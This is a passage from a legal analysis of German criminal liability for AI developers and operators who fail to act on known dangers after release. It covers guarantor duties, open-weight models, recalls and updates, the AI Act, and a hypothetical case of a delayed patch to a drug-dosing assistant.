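A prosecutor might not need to prove a guarantor position if the conduct counts as an act. In the leather spray case, the court treated sales after the crisis meeting as acts. If managers know their chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and keep offering it, a court could say they are actively providing a dangerous service. Ibold's doubts about the line between acts and omissions are most persuasive here, because it is hard to say whether the managers are providing the service or failing to shut it down.

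The reliance theory also covers the user, who cannot inspect the model and probably chose the chatbot because of the company's name. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes gives users less reason to trust a particular answer, but it should not stop them from expecting the company to react when it learns that the answers are injuring people. If a user follows the chatbot's advice and harms someone else, that person is a bystander, and the argument must again rest on the duty to secure a source of danger.

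One could argue against such a duty that chatbots are now so common that their usual risks are part of everyday life. Gleß and Weigend made this point about search engines and online recommendation systems in 2014. But they were writing about privacy, and their reason was that people know their privacy is at risk and keep shopping online anyway. It does not follow that users also accept a risk to their health.

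The developer and the operator may be different companies, as when a health insurer offers its customers a chatbot that uses another company's model. The insurer decides what the chatbot is for and can take it offline. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can correct it or cut off access. Both have some control over the danger, so both could be guarantors. The insurer is likely to hear first from an injured customer, while the developer is better placed to notice that the same fault affects other companies' customers.

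#### A model that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone who downloads them can alter the model and run it on their own computers, if these are powerful enough. The developer normally receives no logs from these copies and cannot update them, display a warning in them or switch them off. This reverses Ibold's comparison with ordinary goods. The leather spray company knew which shops it supplied and could ask for the cans back, whereas the developer may not know who has the weights, and asking for them back would not remove the copies.

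The objection that control ends at release is therefore strongest here. Two of Ibold's reasons still apply, namely that the developer created the risk and that the public cannot understand the model. A third, that the developer can prevent harm most easily, often no longer applies. The duty Gleß and Weigend describe would survive, because it rests on having taken the risk. But it would require much less, because the law cannot demand the impossible. The developer could still publish a warning, offer a corrected version and remove the faulty one from its own website. As long as it keeps the faulty model available there, it controls new downloads, and a prosecutor could treat each one as a further release.

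Reliance on the developer is also weaker because many people who download weights can test the model themselves, although testing will not reveal every fault. Schünemann limits the duty to branded goods, which might include a model from a well-known company but hardly one uploaded anonymously. If a later user retrains the model to remove its safeguards, that user at least partly creates the resulting danger.

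The operator is much better able to prevent harm than the developer. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep logs, limit what staff use it for and switch it off. Its patients trust the hospital and may never learn who developed the model. The hospital would therefore be a guarantor under each of these theories, even if the developer were not. But it can respond only to dangers it knows about or should discover, and the developer may learn of a fault first, through reports from other users. A public warning may then be the developer's only way to reach the hospital.

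## What must be done after release, and when failure is a crime

A developer who is a guarantor must do what is necessary and possible to avert the harm. Section 13 does not specify what that involves for a product already on the market. Criminal lawyers draw on the steps that civil courts have developed in product liability cases, but they disagree about how much weight civil duties should have in a criminal trial.

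### From monitoring to recall

The duty to monitor starts at release and does not depend on any suspicion of danger. Civil lawyers distinguish between passive monitoring, in which a company evaluates the complaints that reach it, and active monitoring, in which it looks for dangers itself. In *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a dissertation on civil liability for smart products, Brenner (2025) considers how far these duties now extend to sensor data and social media.

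Ibold would require more monitoring from AI developers than from other manufacturers, because it is hard to predict what will disrupt a system if nobody understands why it works. She compares AI to medicines, whose makers must run clinical trials before launch and keep monitoring the drugs afterwards.

A company that receives reports of injuries must investigate, and it may have to protect users before the investigation is finished. The managers in the leather spray case were convicted even though they had been waiting for proof of a defect.

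The company's duty depends on what will avert the danger. A warning is enough if users can understand it and protect themselves, for example by switching off a lane-keeping assistant near roadworks. Otherwise the company may have to restrict the product's functions, correct it with an update, withdraw it from sale or recall the units customers already have. Withdrawal protects only future customers, so it is rarely enough on its own.

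Starting from a civil judgment of the BGH on care beds, Brenner identifies two situations in which a company may have to go beyond a warning and recall the product. The first is when users cannot judge the danger from the warning and adapt to it, and the second is when there is reason to think that they will ignore the warning and endanger other people. The second matters most for bystanders, such as pedestrians, because a warning does not protect them if the driver ignores it.

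Cost matters little when people's health is at stake. In the leather spray case, the BGH held that protecting consumers took priority over the company's economic interests. The duty has no fixed end date, although Brenner accepts that a duty to recall can weaken into a duty to warn as a product ages.

### Can an update replace a recall?

Three cases that Brenner collects from the news show that software can fix some dangerous products but not others. After security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, the manufacturer provided an update. Intel's Basis Peak smartwatches overheated and burned some wearers, and Intel recalled them after trying, apparently without success, to develop a software fix. Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones could catch fire, and because some owners kept them anyway, Samsung prepared an update that would stop the battery from charging.

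An update can replace a recall if it removes the danger soon enough and as reliably as taking the product back would. An update is more likely to suffice for an AI system than for an overheating watch, because the AI system's fault usually lies in the software. But correcting a learned model can also change its behaviour in situations that used to be safe, so the developer has to test the correction. If testing takes weeks, the company must warn users or disable the dangerous function in the meantime. An update also doesn't fix downloaded copies of a model that the developer cannot reach.

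A remote shutdown works even if the owner ignores every warning, but it takes away something the owner has paid for. According to Brenner, imposing an update on the owner interferes with the owner's rights and needs a justification. In his view, people who leave automatic updates switched on implicitly agree to changes in their data, but not to losing the use of the product. The company might instead rely on a contract term, the defence of others or necessity. Since criminal law cannot require a company to do something unlawful, it has a duty to shut a product down only where one of these justifications applies. Even then, the shutdown must not cause more harm than it prevents, as it might if a hospital suddenly lost a system its staff depended on.

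### How product safety rules affect the criminal duty

The AI Act, an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, has rules on monitoring systems after release, taking corrective action and reporting incidents. Ibold finished her book before the regulation was final and used the text negotiated in December 2023. Her argument depends on the regulation's basic design, which places detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems and foundation models and few on anyone else.

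Ibold denies that such duties can make a manufacturer a guarantor, but she argues that they help determine what a guarantor must do. When lawmakers set a safety requirement, they have already weighed the technology's benefits against its dangers, so whether a company stays within the permitted risk depends on whether it meets the requirement. Ibold would apply this even to a technically outdated rule, because the law would contradict itself if it prescribed conduct and then condemned it. Other scholars would let criminal courts demand more up-to-date precautions.

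Complying with a rule protects a company from liability only for the risk that the rule addresses. In a civil case about a galvanising spray, the manufacturer had printed the prescribed warning on the can. The BGH held that this was not enough, because the warning concerned the propellant gas and the danger came from the substance sprayed with it.

A breach likewise counts only if the rule exists to protect life and health. Ibold excludes duties to keep technical documentation and logs, because their main purpose is to help people find out afterwards what went wrong. A manager who neglected the logs is therefore not guilty of negligent killing for that reason alone. Incident reports are harder to classify because they document what happened but can also lead the authorities to step in, as the health authorities did before the leather spray recall.

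Many of the AI Act's requirements are general, and technical standards spell out the details. A company that follows the recognised standards is presumed to have met the legal requirements, and Ibold would extend this presumption to criminal trials. But she would not let a court treat a departure from the standards as evidence of a breach, because EU law deliberately leaves companies free to meet the requirements in other ways.

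For systems below the high-risk category, many of the duties come from general product safety law, including the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since the end of 2024. Courts can develop more specific requirements for these systems, for example on the quality of training data, but Ibold argues that such requirements must remain less strict than those for high-risk systems.

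According to Ibold, the criminal law scholar Brian Valerius would instead determine negligence only from the principles of civil product liability, disregarding product safety law, including the AI Act. This has some appeal, because civil courts have decided many cases about particular products and can respond to dangers that no regulator foresaw. But civil judges may also consider whether a company could have insured against the damage or can afford to pay, which should not affect whether a manager goes to prison. Ibold's approach is better because under Valerius's, someone could be convicted despite doing exactly what a safety regulation required. The two approaches will often lead to the same result, though, because civil liability and product safety law impose largely parallel duties.

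### Who inside the company is liable

The duties described so far belong to the company, but German criminal courts can convict only individuals, and only those who breached a duty of their own. The authorities can still fine the company under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, and the courts can confiscate what it gained.

Beck's *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* gives an example of how many people may be involved. A self-driving taxi fails to detect a white lorry in bright sunlight, hits it and injures a pedestrian. A company made the car, a programmer had not thought of this situation, an authority had approved the car, someone else owned it, and the driver was watching a film.

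In product cases, the courts start with top management and work downwards, rather than starting with the person closest to the accident. In the thalidomide case, prosecutors charged all the managing directors, three heads of division, two heads of department and the employee responsible for the drug. Ibold defends this approach, arguing that responsibility should follow the power to decide. Even if an engineer made the mistake, the managers decided to sell the product and leave it on the market.

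Managers can delegate most of this work. If they do, they must choose suitable people, instruct them, check their work at least occasionally and make sure that information reaches whoever needs it. They must also ensure that the company has the necessary expertise, and may have to be briefed on basic technical questions, but they need not become engineers. The more dangerous and complex the product, the more organisation and control the law requires. Ibold would set a higher standard for AI than for conventional technology, because the risks of AI are harder to predict.

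Colleagues with separate responsibilities do not have to supervise one another. They must pass on important information but may trust each other unless there are concrete signs that someone is unreliable. A software developer, for instance, is not responsible for badly chosen training data if only a data scientist could have noticed the problem.

This trust requires a clear division of work. In a case about the Wuppertal suspension railway, four workers had a joint safety task and divided it among themselves. One made a mistake that led to an accident, and the BGH did not accept the others' defence that they had trusted him. Trust is also limited in a crisis that affects the whole company. In the leather spray case, all the managing directors had to deal with the injuries, whatever their departments. None of them could argue that the others would have outvoted him anyway.

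Ibold would require more checking when several companies are involved, because none of them can see how the others work. A developer that buys training data should have experts test samples of it, and a company that builds on another firm's foundation model should employ people who understand such models. She argues that managers may not trust the AI system itself as they would a colleague, because the system cannot bear responsibility. How far people may rely on it is therefore a question of permitted risk.

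### A delayed patch and a patient's death

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that recommends drug doses and runs on the hospitals' own computers. After months of normal use, it starts recommending overdoses for some patients with kidney disease. Hospitals complain, and the company's engineers write a patch. In tests on recorded cases, the patch stops 70 per cent of the dangerous recommendations. The managers hold it back for three weeks so that it can go out with a planned release. In the second week, a doctor follows one of the dangerous recommendations and the patient dies of the overdose.

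Assume the managers are guarantors on one of the grounds discussed earlier. A short delay to check that the patch caused no new errors might have been reasonable, but waiting for a convenient release date was not. They also failed to warn the hospitals in the meantime.

Medical experts can establish that the overdose killed the patient, even if nobody knows why the assistant recommended it. Ibold points out that the AI's opacity usually causes no difficulty at this stage. The effects of an overdose or a car crash, unlike those of the leather spray, are well understood. It is harder to show that the patient would have lived if the managers had released the patch.

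#### The avoidability test

The courts apply a strict form of hypothetical causation that requires near certainty, which scholars call the avoidability test. If the only evidence is that the patch stops 70 per cent of the errors, the error in this patient's case may have been among the other 30 per cent. The court must resolve that doubt in the managers' favour, so it cannot convict them of a completed killing.

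Even a much better patch might not change this. In 1987 the BGH acquitted a doctor who had wrongly failed to give a patient radiotherapy. The treatment would have prolonged life by five to ten years in 90 per cent of cases, but the court could not rule out that this patient was among the other 10 per cent.

The percentage describes dangerous recommendations in general, though, and the court has to decide about only one. Experts could enter the patient's data into the patched version. If it reliably recommends a safe dose, the prosecutor may be able to prove that the patch would have changed the recommendation. This test requires the same model in the same condition. According to Ibold, that may be impossible if the system has continued to learn and nobody can reconstruct the data it learned from. Logs can show the system's inputs and outputs, but usually not how they were connected. If the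 assistant gives different answers to the same question, repeated tests will only produce another percentage.

The prosecutor could instead argue that the managers should have told hospitals to stop using the assistant for patients with kidney disease. If the hospitals had complied, this would have prevented all the dangerous recommendations. The court would then have to be almost certain that this hospital would have read the warning in time and followed it, and that the doctor would have chosen a safe dose without the assistant. The leather spray case raised the same kind of question, because the effect of a recall depended on how people would have responded.

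#### The risk-increase theory

Under Claus Roxin's risk-increase theory, it is enough that the breach of duty made the harm more likely or, for an omission, that the required act would have made it less likely. The standard example is a lorry driver who overtook a drunk cyclist too closely. The cyclist swerved under the lorry and died, but he would probably have died even if the driver had kept the proper distance. The BGH held that the driver was not liable for the death, whereas supporters of the theory would convict him because he had increased the danger.

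Under this theory, the managers caused the patient's death in the legal sense, because the patch would have reduced the risk by 70 per cent. Opacity would matter much less, since developers can measure error rates without understanding how a system reaches its decisions. In Ibold's example, a defect raises a system's error rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent. That increase is enough under the risk-increase theory but not under the avoidability test.

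The BGH rejects the theory. Its supporters change what the prosecutor has to prove, but they reply that they do not lower the standard of proof, because the court must still be convinced that the risk increased. Some of them, including Schünemann, do not apply the theory to omissions under current law. Section 13 punishes failing to avert a result, and it is hard to say that the managers failed to avert a death that the patch might not have prevented. On the 70 per cent figure alone, a German court would have to acquit them of the completed offence.

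#### Negligence or intent

The managers acted intentionally if they realised that patients might die during the delay and accepted that possibility. They were negligent if they seriously trusted that nobody would die, or if they failed to consider the danger although they should have. What they had read and what they said when they postponed the patch would be important evidence.

If the developers were only negligent and the prosecutor cannot prove hypothetical causation, they are not guilty of killing the patient, because there is no offence of attempted negligent killing. If they accepted that patients might die and believed that the patch could save them, they may still be guilty of attempted manslaughter by omission. The same was true of the man who left his beaten wife without help.

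The result could be different if the assistant ran on the company's own servers, because a court might then regard continuing to provide it as an act. Ibold notes that, for intentional offences committed by acting, the courts do not ask whether lawful conduct would have prevented the harm. The prosecutor would have to prove intent and show that the assistant's recommendation led to the death, but the managers could no longer rely on the fact that the patch missed 30 per cent of errors.

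### The responsibility gap

Ibold concludes that harm can result from a company's work without anyone being criminally liable for it. The courts try to prevent this by giving many people duties to organise, supervise and inform. But people are allowed to rely on their colleagues, and courts cannot blame them for missing something that their job did not require them to know and their training did not enable them to see. Harm without criminal liability will be more common when a product needs more specialists.

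In her example, a company builds a high-risk system on another firm's foundation model. The model's developers may say that nobody told them what information the company needed. The company may answer that it did not know enough about the model to ask. If the court cannot resolve this, it must acquit both sides. Civil law can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer in such cases, but doing so in a criminal trial would violate the defendant's constitutional rights.

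The gap is narrower for the managers in the dosage case, because they knew about the errors and decided to wait. It would be wider if the complaints had never reached them. A prosecutor could then accuse them of organising the company badly, but would have to prove that better organisation would have saved the patient, which is even harder than proving what the patch would have done.

New endangerment offences could close part of the gap. They would punish people for creating or ignoring a danger, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular death was avoidable. Ibold discusses a general offence for AI products and more specific ones. She notes that the constitution does not prevent lawmakers from criminalising conduct that takes place well before any harm.

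A general offence would still leave the courts to decide which risks are permitted, and developers might find it hard to tell in advance what was punishable. A narrower offence, such as failing to act on a known and serious danger, would be easier to follow. It would cover the managers who held back the patch, even if the patch would not have saved this patient. But it would not help if the complaints had got lost between departments, because the prosecutor would still have to find someone who knew about the danger and could have acted.
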